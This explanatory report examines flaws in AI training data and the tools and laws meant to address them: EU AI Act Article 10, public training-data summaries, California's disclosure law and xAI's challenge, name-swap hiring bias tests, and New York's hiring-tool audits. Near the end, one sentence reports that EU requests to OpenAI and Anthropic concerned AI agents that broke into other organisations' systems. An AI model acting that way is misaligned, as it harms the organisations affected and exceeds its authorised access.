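Developers can apparently change this behaviour. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate on the older set of questions fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the revised set, so it doesn't show that the newer model guesses more.

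A model that reliably declines to answer when it lacks the information would help the benefits office find gaps in its data. If claimants asked about the lung-disease payment and the chatbot said it didn't know, the office could log those questions and find out what its files lack. But the log would reveal only the gaps that somebody had asked about. It would also miss most outdated and biased answers, because in those cases the chatbot has an answer to give.

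Models can be good at declining questions about new events and still repeat old facts. Pęzik and colleagues asked models about the news and told them to write "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. For events after the last drop in each model's scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95%, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model, declined only 13%. Many of these questions contained a clue that the answer was too new for the model to know, such as a recent date or an event it had never encountered. A question about who coaches a team contains no such clue, so a model that has learned the previous coach's name can still give that name.

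### Asking a model about its own cutoff or bias

Asking a model what is wrong with its training data would be simpler. Pęzik and colleagues asked 35 models for their knowledge cutoff and compared the answers with the dates developers had published, which were available for 23 of the models. Six models gave the same month as the developer, and the other 17 gave an earlier one. Some were a month early, but GPT-4o mini was two years early and both GPT-OSS models were almost three years early.

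One possible reason is that people keep writing about events for years afterwards, so the training data contains relatively little about the last months before a cutoff. Another is that the models repeat statements about older chatbots from their training data. Several gave dates in or around September 2021, the published cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

Even a matching date is weak evidence that a model can examine its own knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B gave December 2023, the date its developer, Meta, had stated, but its scores on the news questions dropped in March 2023. It probably learned the official date during post-training or from published text. Customers benefit when a developer teaches a model to state a correct date, but they still depend on the developer for it.

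There is less evidence on whether models can report their own biases. If a claimant asks the benefits chatbot whether it treats foreign names unfairly, the chatbot may repeat what people commonly write about AI and bias, or give a polite answer it learned in post-training. The office could test such reports by asking the chatbot to predict how its response to a claim would change under another name, then submitting the claim under both names. If the predictions were accurate over several hundred claims, the office would have some reason to trust the reports, though it would already have learned about the bias by comparing the responses.

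### Models that screen datasets

Developers also use models to inspect data before training, as the Apertus team did with its toxicity classifiers. The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research organisation, has a newer tool called UnBias-Plus that flags biased language in text and training data, according to Digital Journal's *A new Vector tool screens AI training data for bias* (2026).

A screening model has an advantage over a model in training because it can apply what it learned from other data. It might recognise "evasive" as a loaded word even though the caseworkers considered it normal. However, if both models learned from much the same web text, they may have the same blind spots.

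Screening can save a lot of reading even when it makes many mistakes. Suppose 200 of the office's 10,000 case notes are slanted, and a screening model catches 80% of the slanted notes but wrongly flags 5% of the fair ones. It would flag 160 slanted notes and 490 fair ones. About three quarters of its warnings would be false, but a person would have to read only 650 notes instead of 10,000. They would miss 40 of the slanted notes.

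These tools work best when the flaw is visible in a single document. No post from Alderton is biased or false, so a program that checks each post separately would approve the whole collection. A better program could count the posts by renters and owners and find that one group wrote 80% of them, but it would have nothing to compare that figure with. Counting the suspicions in the case notes would likewise reveal a difference between groups of claimants, but not whether that difference was justified.

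### What outside information changes

A model can't detect flaws in its training data if it has only that data and no information about how people collected it. More computing power or a better measure of confidence would not help it tell Alderton from Birchwood, but a small amount of outside information would. If a researcher visited 50 randomly chosen households, about 25 would be renting if the town were Alderton and about 40 if it were Birchwood, a difference that chance would rarely hide. Those 50 visits would be more useful than another million posts. Once the researcher knew which town it was, the developer could weight the existing posts correctly without collecting more.

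A search tool helps only if it finds a source that recorded the world differently from the training data. A search of Alderton's online forums would return more posts by renters, while a search of official statistics could return the census. For the carer's rate, the office doesn't need a probe to decide when to search, because it can make the chatbot consult the ministry's table for every question about rates. A probe would be more useful for a general assistant, which answers too many kinds of question for anyone to write such rules and would be slow or expensive if it searched every time.

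Dated records can also help with facts they don't cover. Elbadry and colleagues trained their probe on the four original kinds of fact, then tested it on 14 other kinds, including media affiliations and titles. Its score fell but still averaged 0.79. They have not tested it on laws or medical guidelines, which matter more to a benefits office or a hospital than facts such as who coaches a football team. Their approach would also need new records for each new model, since a fact that is out of date for one model may be current for the next.

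For bias, the outside information has to be a judgement from people who didn't produce the data. The benefits office could remove the names from 200 old claims and ask caseworkers from another region to reassess them. If they called claimants with foreign names evasive no more often than the others, the office would have good evidence that the original notes were slanted. It could then correct the labels or use the new assessments to test the chatbot. More generally, Lin and colleagues describe how a researcher with correct answers from the target population can compare a model's actual errors with the worst-case formula and estimate how strong the hidden differences must have been.

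The second group of caseworkers might share the first group's prejudice and recognise foreign claimants from their streets or their wording. If so, agreement between the two groups would not show that the notes were fair.

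## What rules on training data require and what they have produced

A model can't learn from Alderton's posts that renters post more often than owners, but whoever collected the posts might know. Laws can require such people to check their data or describe it to the public. The EU's AI Act does both. Its quality requirements for the data behind high-risk uses don't apply yet, but companies that make general-purpose models must already publish a summary of their training data. California has its own disclosure law. If overseeing data first makes sense, rules like these should lead to better datasets, or at least help outsiders predict where a model will go wrong.

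### Article 10, phrase by phrase

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers data for high-risk systems. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan as examples. Some uses in public services also count. A benefits chatbot that only explains the rules might not be high-risk, but one that helps decide who receives a payment probably would be.

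The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the wording as amended in July 2026. It deals with some of the four flaws much better than others:

| Phrase in Article 10 | Flaw | What the phrase leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "sufficiently representative" | Unrepresentative data | How much is sufficient |
| "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" | Unrepresentative data | How closely the data must match the setting |
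| "complete" | Incomplete data | What to do about cases nobody has thought of |
| "relevant data gaps or shortcomings" | Incomplete data | How a developer should find the gaps |
| "free of errors" | Stale data, in part | Whether a figure that was once right is an error |
| "updating" | Stale data | When or how often to update |
| "possible biases" | Biased data | How to recognise a slanted judgement |
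| "supposed to measure and represent" | Biased data | Whether the developer's assumption is true |

The requirements on representativeness are the most detailed. Datasets must have suitable statistical properties for the people the system will be used on, and must reflect the place where it will be used. The benefits office would therefore have to notice and deal with its shortage of rural enquiries. The Article also ties these requirements to the system's intended purpose, and in this respect it follows the use-first view that no dataset is representative in general.

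The last phrase in the table, which requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data measures, may be the most useful. The American hospital program predicted costs instead of illness. If its developers had had to write "we assume that patients who cost more are sicker", a doctor reading that might well have objected. Similarly, somebody using Alderton's posts to estimate how many people rent would have to state the assumption that renters and owners post equally often. The rule wouldn't show that an assumption was false, but it would let other people check it.

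Developers must look for biases in their data that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures against them. They must pay particular attention when a system's output influences its later input, as it does when poor answers drive rural claimants away and the office retrains its chatbot on the enquiries that remain. It is less clear what the Article requires when caseworkers have written "evasive" in the case notes. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* reproduces an explanatory passage of the Act that extends the quality requirements to "the labels" in a dataset. That covers the caseworkers' judgements, but an inspector would still have to show that those judgements were unfair.

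Outdated data gets the least attention. "Updating" appears once, in a list of ways to prepare data. The data must reflect four aspects of the setting, and time isn't one of them. An office that trained its chatbot on the correct carer's rate would have met the requirement on the day of training, even if parliament raised the rate a month later. The Article also covers only training, validation and testing data, so it would not cover an old leaflet that the chatbot looks up. The Act's separate duty to monitor systems after launch suits that problem better, but that is oversight of the system in use rather than of the data.

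The Commission's original proposal would have required datasets to be free of errors and complete. The final text requires this only "to the best extent possible". No large dataset could have met the original requirement, but the final wording makes it easy for a developer to argue that it did what it could.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

The benefits office may need to know claimants' ethnicity to find out whether its chatbot treats ethnic groups differently. EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and political opinions. The AI Act originally made an exception for developers checking high-risk systems for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that exception into a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models.

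An organisation may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must replace names with codes, control and record who has access, keep the data from all other parties, and write down why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The EU's data protection authorities had asked in January for this permission to remain narrow, according to the National Law Review.

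These conditions protect claimants, but they also limit what the office can learn. The office can test the chatbot by swapping the names on invented claims, which doesn't use anybody's real ethnicity, so it would have to explain why that test wasn't enough. It might argue that the chatbot could be recognising foreign claimants by their street or wording, clues that are hard to reproduce in invented claims. The ban on sharing the data would make it difficult for an independent auditor to repeat the analysis. After deleting the data, the office would have to collect it again to check the next version of the chatbot.

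The regulation also states that the wider permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. An organisation can therefore choose not to look, unless it develops a high-risk system and Article 10 applies to it.

### Later deadlines and missing standards

Article 10 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and public services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone the permission to use sensitive data, so developers can start looking for bias before Article 10 requires them to.

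Some systems will have even longer to comply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market by December 2027 will have to comply only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An employer with an old hiring model therefore has a reason not to redesign it, even if doing so would make it fairer.

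EU lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay: member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities, and the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

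The two unfinished standards that matter most for training data are prEN 18283, on bias, and prEN 18284, on data quality and governance. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported in July that both drafts had gone to the Commission and that public consultation was expected in September.

These standards could define "sufficiently representative". For example, the benefits office might raise the rural share of its files from 10% to 20%, when a third of its claimants are rural. If a standard set a minimum share, the office could count its files to see whether it complied. A standard could instead require a minimum accuracy for each group, but then the office would have to test the finished chatbot to find out whether its data was good enough. Until the standards appear and the duty applies, no one can measure whether Article 10 improves datasets.

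### Public summaries of training data

The AI Act has a separate rule for general-purpose models, which companies can adapt to many uses. Article 53(1)(d) requires developers of these models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, but it doesn't require that content to be of good quality. The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce their rights, especially under copyright and data protection law.

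The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form that developers have to fill in. They must give the size of the training data in broad bands, its main sources and languages, and the period of collection. They must also list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped by amount of data collected, or the top 5% if they are small companies, according to PYMNTS. The duty has applied to new models, including free and open-source ones, since August 2025. Developers of older models have until August 2027, and the Commission's *General FAQ* tells them to explain any gaps left by information they can't recover.

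The Commission gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026. In January, researchers had found only five summaries. AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 in early August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and has since found 80 and graded 64 of them. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* page also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but don't have one. Enforcement, or the prospect of it, seems to have led many companies to publish something.

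Most of what developers published is vague. In August, AIAL found that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most named Common Crawl as a source but didn't say which of its dated archives they had used. Without the archive's date, nobody can check how old the pages are, and old pages can lead to outdated answers. Developers also described their filters with phrases such as "may use", so a reader couldn't tell whether they had applied them.

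OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a typical example. OpenAI reports "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text, the highest band on the form. It describes the languages as "multilingual, with strong English coverage" and mentions substantial amounts of other languages, but gives no percentages. In the field for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists types of site, such as legal resources and "region-specific portals". It also writes that its description applies to all later releases in the model's lifecycle, which presumably include GPT-6.2 Astra.

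AIAL gave this summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The Swiss model Apertus got an A and an A+ on the same template, and two small models from the French company Pleias got A+ for both. Fuller answers are therefore possible, though they are easier for these developers, which trained on openly available data and have less reason to fear that listing their sources will help a competitor or lead to a copyright claim.

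### The first requests for information

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than thirty companies received requests, one set about the safety of the most advanced models and the other about copyright and transparency. The second set went especially to companies that had not published summaries or joined voluntary talks. A misleading reply can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

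Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Neither account mentions questions about whether training data is representative or up to date. The requests could still lead to more detailed summaries, and the Commission can also evaluate the models themselves. But so far officials have used their powers over training data mainly to protect its owners rather than the people who receive a model's answers.

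### California's law and xAI's challenge

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish documentation about its training data, including "a high-level summary of the datasets" (California *Civil Code section 3111*). The law covers systems released since 2022 and sets no minimum company size (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It also applies to people who substantially change a system, for example by fine-tuning it. Unlike a rule based on a compute threshold, it can therefore cover a small model trained on an organisation's own files.

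The law lists 12 topics that developers have to cover, including the sources or owners of their datasets, the kinds and approximate number of data points, and whether they bought or licensed the data. They must also disclose how they cleaned the data, when they collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. None of the topics is specifically about how much of the data comes from each language, region or group of people.

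OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. OpenAI writes that it uses public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The summary mentions "trillions of tokens" and "a variety of techniques" for processing them, but does not name any dataset or language. Anthropic's first disclosure was similarly general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

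OpenAI's two disclosures are also hard to reconcile. In the Californian one, the company says it began collecting data in about 2018, but in the European one it says the collection period for crawled data began in about March 2013, before OpenAI existed. The earlier date may refer to pages someone else archived, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in either document.

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it. The company argues that the state is violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and is also forcing it to give away trade secrets. It says even a partial list of sources could show competitors which data to collect. California replies that the summaries contain ordinary facts about a product. In MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), the state's attorney general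 argues that they help consumers choose between models. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), a group of AI researchers supports the state, arguing that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its data.

In March, a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training-transparency law and criticised the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so companies still have to publish their summaries. A ruling for xAI could also threaten other AI disclosure laws,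 according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

The strength of each side's argument depends on how much detail the law requires. If a summary like OpenAI's is enough, xAI would reveal few secrets, but consumers would have little to compare. If the law requires companies to name their datasets and give quantities, the summaries would be more useful and xAI's objection would be more serious.

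### What a list of sources leaves out

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that more detailed lists would solve the problem. He cites Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found in December 2025 that the composition of training data was still among the most opaque aspects of AI systems. Developers were most secretive about how they acquire data and what its characteristics are. This finding is a baseline for the new laws and can't show whether they work, because California's took effect a month later and the EU began enforcing its own the following August.

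Orr's main argument is that knowing what a dataset contains doesn't tell you why someone included it. Developers build datasets through trial and error, making many small decisions, but they tend to document the process as an orderly sequence of steps. Readers then can't see the alternatives, or which decisions they might have disputed.

His best example is the web crawler, a program that finds and copies pages. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own, but outsiders don't know how these crawlers find pages or which pages they collect first. Research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked pages in English from established institutions, which would make a model's training data less representative and more out of date.

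A ministry's website might have an old leaflet on the carer's payment, linked from 40 other pages, and a new one with a different rate, linked from two. A crawler that prioritises well-linked pages may copy the old leaflet and reach its limit before it gets to the new one. A crawler that prioritises recent pages would do the opposite. The developer's list of domains would include the ministry's website in both cases, so a reader could not tell from the list which rate the model had learned.

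Rules could also require developers to disclose the crawler's priorities, but a company that describes the languages in its data only as "multilingual" could describe those priorities just as vaguely. The Apertus team's published comparison of candidate datasets is more useful because it shows that the team chose data for benchmark performance, and readers can dispute that choice.

### More exact rules

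Supporters of data oversight can reply that these results show only what weak rules produce. California asked for a high-level summary, and OpenAI provided one. The EU asks for domain names in its template, but the Commission has only been able to fine companies for leaving them out since August. Article 10, which goes furthest, doesn't apply yet. None of this shows that strict rules would fail.

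Yalta and Yalta (2026), in *Smart Data Portfolios*, propose numerical rules. They point out that existing documentation covers datasets and models one at a time. A datasheet describes a dataset, and a model card, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, summarises how a model behaves, including its accuracy for different groups. Neither sets out how an organisation should combine several data sources.

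Their proposal borrows from the regulation of banks, which can choose their own investments within set limits on risk. A regulator would divide data into categories, decide which ones developers may use, and set a minimum or maximum share for each. The developer would then choose the shares (w) that give the best performance within those limits:

maximise R(w), subject to G(w) ≤ risk cap, lᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ uᵢ and Σwᵢ = 1

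Here wᵢ is the share of category i in the training mixture, and lᵢ and uᵢ are its lower and upper limits. R measures how well a model trained on that mixture performs. G measures the risk, including unequal results for different groups, poorly documented sources and unreliable behaviour when conditions change. The developer would report its choices to the regulator and, in a simpler form, to consumers.

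For the benefits office, a regulator might prohibit rate tables that are no longer valid, limit caseworkers' notes to 20% of the training data, and require at least 30% of the enquiries to come from rural areas. Such rules would give the office a clear target, and an inspector could check them much more easily than a requirement that the data be "sufficiently representative".

However, the office could meet the target without improving its data. If it had 9,000 urban enquiries and 1,000 rural ones, it could reach 30% by counting each rural enquiry almost four times. The limit on caseworkers' notes would also reduce the influence of their prejudice without removing it. Data can go out of date while its category's share stays the same, so somebody would have to keep checking that the tables in the "current" category were still current.

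The proposal also depends on testing models. Nobody can calculate R from a dataset alone, because R is the performance of a model trained on that dataset. Measuring unequal results for different groups, one of the main parts of G, likewise requires a trained model. A regulator would therefore need evidence from trained models before it could choose sensible limits for the data.

### Predicting a wrong answer from a disclosure

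OpenAI's summaries would not help an outsider predict that a chatbot will ask people with foreign names for extra proof, because they give no information about how the training data describes any group. The phrase "strong English coverage" suggests that the model will work better in English than in Fongbe, but most people would have guessed that already.

In the European summary, OpenAI writes that it collected crawled data until about May 2026 and some other data no later than 6 August. An outsider could predict from these dates that the original GPT-6 Astra hadn't learned about a benefit rate that changed in October, but the model's release date of 3 September is enough to support the same prediction. For a rate that changed in 2024, the outsider would need to know how much of the text gives the old figure and how much gives the new one, and the summary doesn't include those amounts.

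Access to training data allows better predictions of a model's behaviour. Cheng and colleagues and Yahia and colleagues could search the training text, so they could relate models' preferences for old pages and for stereotypes to what it contained. But the unpredictable bias scores of the 25 data recipes suggest that even with complete access, an outsider could identify likely faults without being sure which would appear in the answers.

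Neither law requires developers to open their data to that kind of search. A less demanding rule could require them to publish roughly how much text each main source contributes from each year and in each language. If an outsider saw, for example, that only 2% of the Hausa text was less than two years old, they would know to test the model's answers in Hausa about recently changed rules.

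## What tests of the finished model find and what they miss

Even if a developer disclosed that little of its Hausa training text was recent, testers would still have to question the model to find out whether its answers were wrong. Most testers get no such disclosure and start by questioning the model. They can submit pairs of inputs that differ in one detail, compare error rates between groups, or keep checking the model's answers after its release.

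### Changing only the name

In a paired test, the benefits office would submit several hundred claims twice, changing only the claimant's name, and count the pairs in which the chatbot asked only one claimant for extra proof. If the names don't matter, those requests should be split about equally between the two groups of names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this kind of test on 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real American job advertisements and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the applicant a phone interview. They set the temperature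 to zero so that the model always gave its most likely answer.

The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, chose only the applicant with the white name in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443:

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

To check whether chance could explain this, the researchers used McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs with different decisions:

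(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

If names made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time, so 186 is overwhelming evidence of a difference.

Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four had no clear gap. Two of the nine results were no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. With 14 such tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 51% even if every model is fair.

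A small average gap can hide many decisions that changed with the applicant's name. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the 3.01-point gap, treated the two applicants differently in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. About 2,180 of these decisions favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white one. Most of them cancelled out in the average, but an applicant could still lose an interview because of their name. A model can also show gender bias without clear racial bias. Claude 3 Haiku had no clear racial gap but favoured women by 5.80 points.

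These models were acting as recruiters, whereas a hiring product adds its own instructions, documents and cut-off scores, which can change the results a great deal. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants. Court cases may provide evidence about products in use. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

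### Interviews, salaries and descriptions

Keita and colleagues also tested whether the result depends on which of a model's answers the tester examines. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. Five models, most of them older, then estimated a salary, recommended ten jobs and wrote a short assessment for each version.

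All five models estimated higher average salaries for the male versions of the résumés, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The job lists for men leaned only slightly more towards management. The assessments described women as warmer, largely because they repeated words the researchers had put in the résumés. By contrast, most of the newer models Gao and colleagues tested were more likely to offer women an interview. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different prompts and mostly different models. But an auditor who looked only at interviews might well have missed a gap in estimated pay.

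The résumé versions differed in wording as well as names. The male versions used terms such as "decisive" and "technical lead", while the female versions used terms such as "empathetic" and "people manager". With 300 of the résumés, the researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns, testing four models in two recruiter roles each. The male wording raised the salary estimate in all eight cases, and the male name, title and pronouns raised it in four. In those four, the name, title and pronouns explained between about a third and three fifths of the salary gap. An employer who hid only names, titles and pronouns would therefore leave much of the gap.

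A paired test also depends on whether the model recognises the group. When the researchers asked four models to identify the groups, the models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American ones only 48% of the time. A small gap for Native American applicants might therefore mean that the models often missed the clues, not that they would treat a recognisably Native American applicant fairly.

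### Counting errors by group

If the chatbot misreads a farm worker's seasonal earnings, it will make the same mistake in both copies of the claim, so the office needs to compare error rates instead. It would collect real claims from the city and the countryside, have experienced caseworkers decide each one without seeing the chatbot's answer, and count the chatbot's mistakes in each group.

Suppose the chatbot recommends whether to approve a claim, and the office gets these results:

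| | City | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100 | 100 |
| Claimants entitled to the benefit | 50 | 50 |
| Claims the chatbot approves | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong approvals | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong refusals | 1 | 10 |
| Error rate | 2% | 20% |

An auditor who compared only approval rates would find them exactly equal. Comparing error rates reveals the problem, but someone must first establish the right answers, which makes this test slower and more expensive.

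### How many cases a comparison needs

Smaller differences are harder to detect. For two groups of equal size with true error rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation for the number of cases needed from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For error rates of 5% and 7%, the calculation is

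n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200

If the smaller group makes up 1% of users, a tester who picks cases at random would need about 220,000 to find 2,200 from that group:

| Error rates | Cases per group | Random cases needed if the group is 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 6% | 8,200 | 820,000 |
| 5% and 7% | 2,200 | 220,000 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 43,000 |
| 5% and 20% | 70 | 7,000 |

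The figures in the last column are somewhat too high, because a random sample that large contains so many cases from everybody else that their error rate is known almost exactly. If the small group has the 7% error rate, about 1,290 of its cases would be enough, which would take about 129,000 random cases in all.

Testers don't have to sample at random. If the office picks 2,200 claims from the small group and 2,200 from other claimants, it needs only 4,400. At five minutes a claim, caseworkers could check them in about 370 hours, compared with 10,750 hours for 129,000 claims. But the office has to know which group to look for. It might compare the city with the countryside without thinking to separate seasonal farm workers from other rural claimants. If it also broke the results down by age and type of work, many of the groups would again be too small.

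Paired tests avoid much of this difficulty because a tester can invent as many pairs as necessary, though only for situations they think of.

### Checking after release

To monitor the chatbot in use, the office would log each question and answer, the model version and any documents the chatbot looked up. Each week, caseworkers would check a random sample of answers, plus some extra answers from small groups. They would also repeat a fixed set of tests whenever the supplier updated the model or parliament changed the rates.

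An outdated rate should be easy to catch this way, but a difference between groups could take years to establish. If the chatbot gets 1,000 enquiries a week and 10 come from the small group, the office needs 129 weeks to collect 1,290 cases from that group. Rural claimants who have stopped using the chatbot won't appear in the logs.

Complaints are a cheaper source of evidence, but they are useful only if they reach the agency responsible. New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, had staff call the city's 311 helpline about automated hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached the agency that enforces the city's law on those tools.

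### New York's audits of hiring tools

That law, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023. Employers in New York City that use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The law governs a particular use of automated tools, and the auditor examines the tool's results rather than its training data.

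For tools that select applicants, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool accepts 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. American agencies often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law does not require employers to act when an audit finds a disparity, and that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

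For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for these summaries and found 116 audits published by early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The missing audits don't prove that the other companies broke the law, since some may not use a tool it covers. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

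Many of the ratios are unreliable because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the tool in the example also assessed 50 people whose sex the employer didn't record. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 150, or 27%, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.53. If the tool selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues made the same extreme assumptions about the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

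Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they often left out Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. They may also combine results from several employers, so a company can publish an audit based largely or entirely on other companies' applicants. Some auditors used invented data, including applicant scores from a random number generator. Random scores don't depend on race or sex, so an audit that uses them gives no information about how the tool treats real people.

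For tools that give scores, the auditor compares what share of each group scores above the overall median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), written by staff of the auditing firm Holistic AI before the law took effect, argues that this comparison can hide bias. Suppose half of each group scores above the median, but those people all score 90 in one group and 60 in the other. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, yet an employer who interviews only people with scores above 80 would reject everyone in the second group.

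*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the rules also don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. An audit of the tool alone would miss recruiters who override its recommendations more often for one group than another, as judges in Kentucky did with bail recommendations.

Enforcement was also ineffective, according to the comptroller's audit published in December 2025. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. The agency had received very few complaints and seldom used the technical help available to it, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

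The agency has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It now has more money and staff and is paying closer attention to algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whereas Connecticut's new law will mainly require them to notify workers and applicants. New York's experience is evidence against weak audit rules rather than against testing, because an employer could comply fully, publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

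### The European Commission's power to test models

European officials have much better access than New York's auditors. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, even before their release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Article 92* of the AI Act (European Commission) gives two grounds for an evaluation. Officials may check whether a developer complies with the Act if the developer's written information isn't enough, and they may investigate any systemic risks a model poses.

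Under the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for a model's weights and source code, and for the same access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging of the officials' activity. The list of access they can request doesn't mention training data, but it isn't exhaustive.

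There is no public sign that the Commission has used this power to look for bias. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December the Commission told Bloomberg it had only sent the two companies requests for information and was assessing their replies. Those requests were about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. A benefits tool that treated claimants unfairly would fit more naturally under the rules for high-risk uses, which don't apply yet.

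### Old answers and narrow questions

Tests can have the same flaws as training data. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five widely used benchmarks for factual accuracy, released between 2017 and 2023. For questions whose answers change over time, it compared the official answers with information found online in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of those official answers were out of date, depending on the benchmark. One answer key still named China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it.

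A model can therefore be marked wrong for giving a correct answer. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer but disagreed with the official one on 17% to 24% of these questions. The figures are approximate, because the researchers collected the current answers automatically and a manual check found about 90% of them accurate. The figures also cover only questions whose answers change over time, not the rest of the benchmarks.

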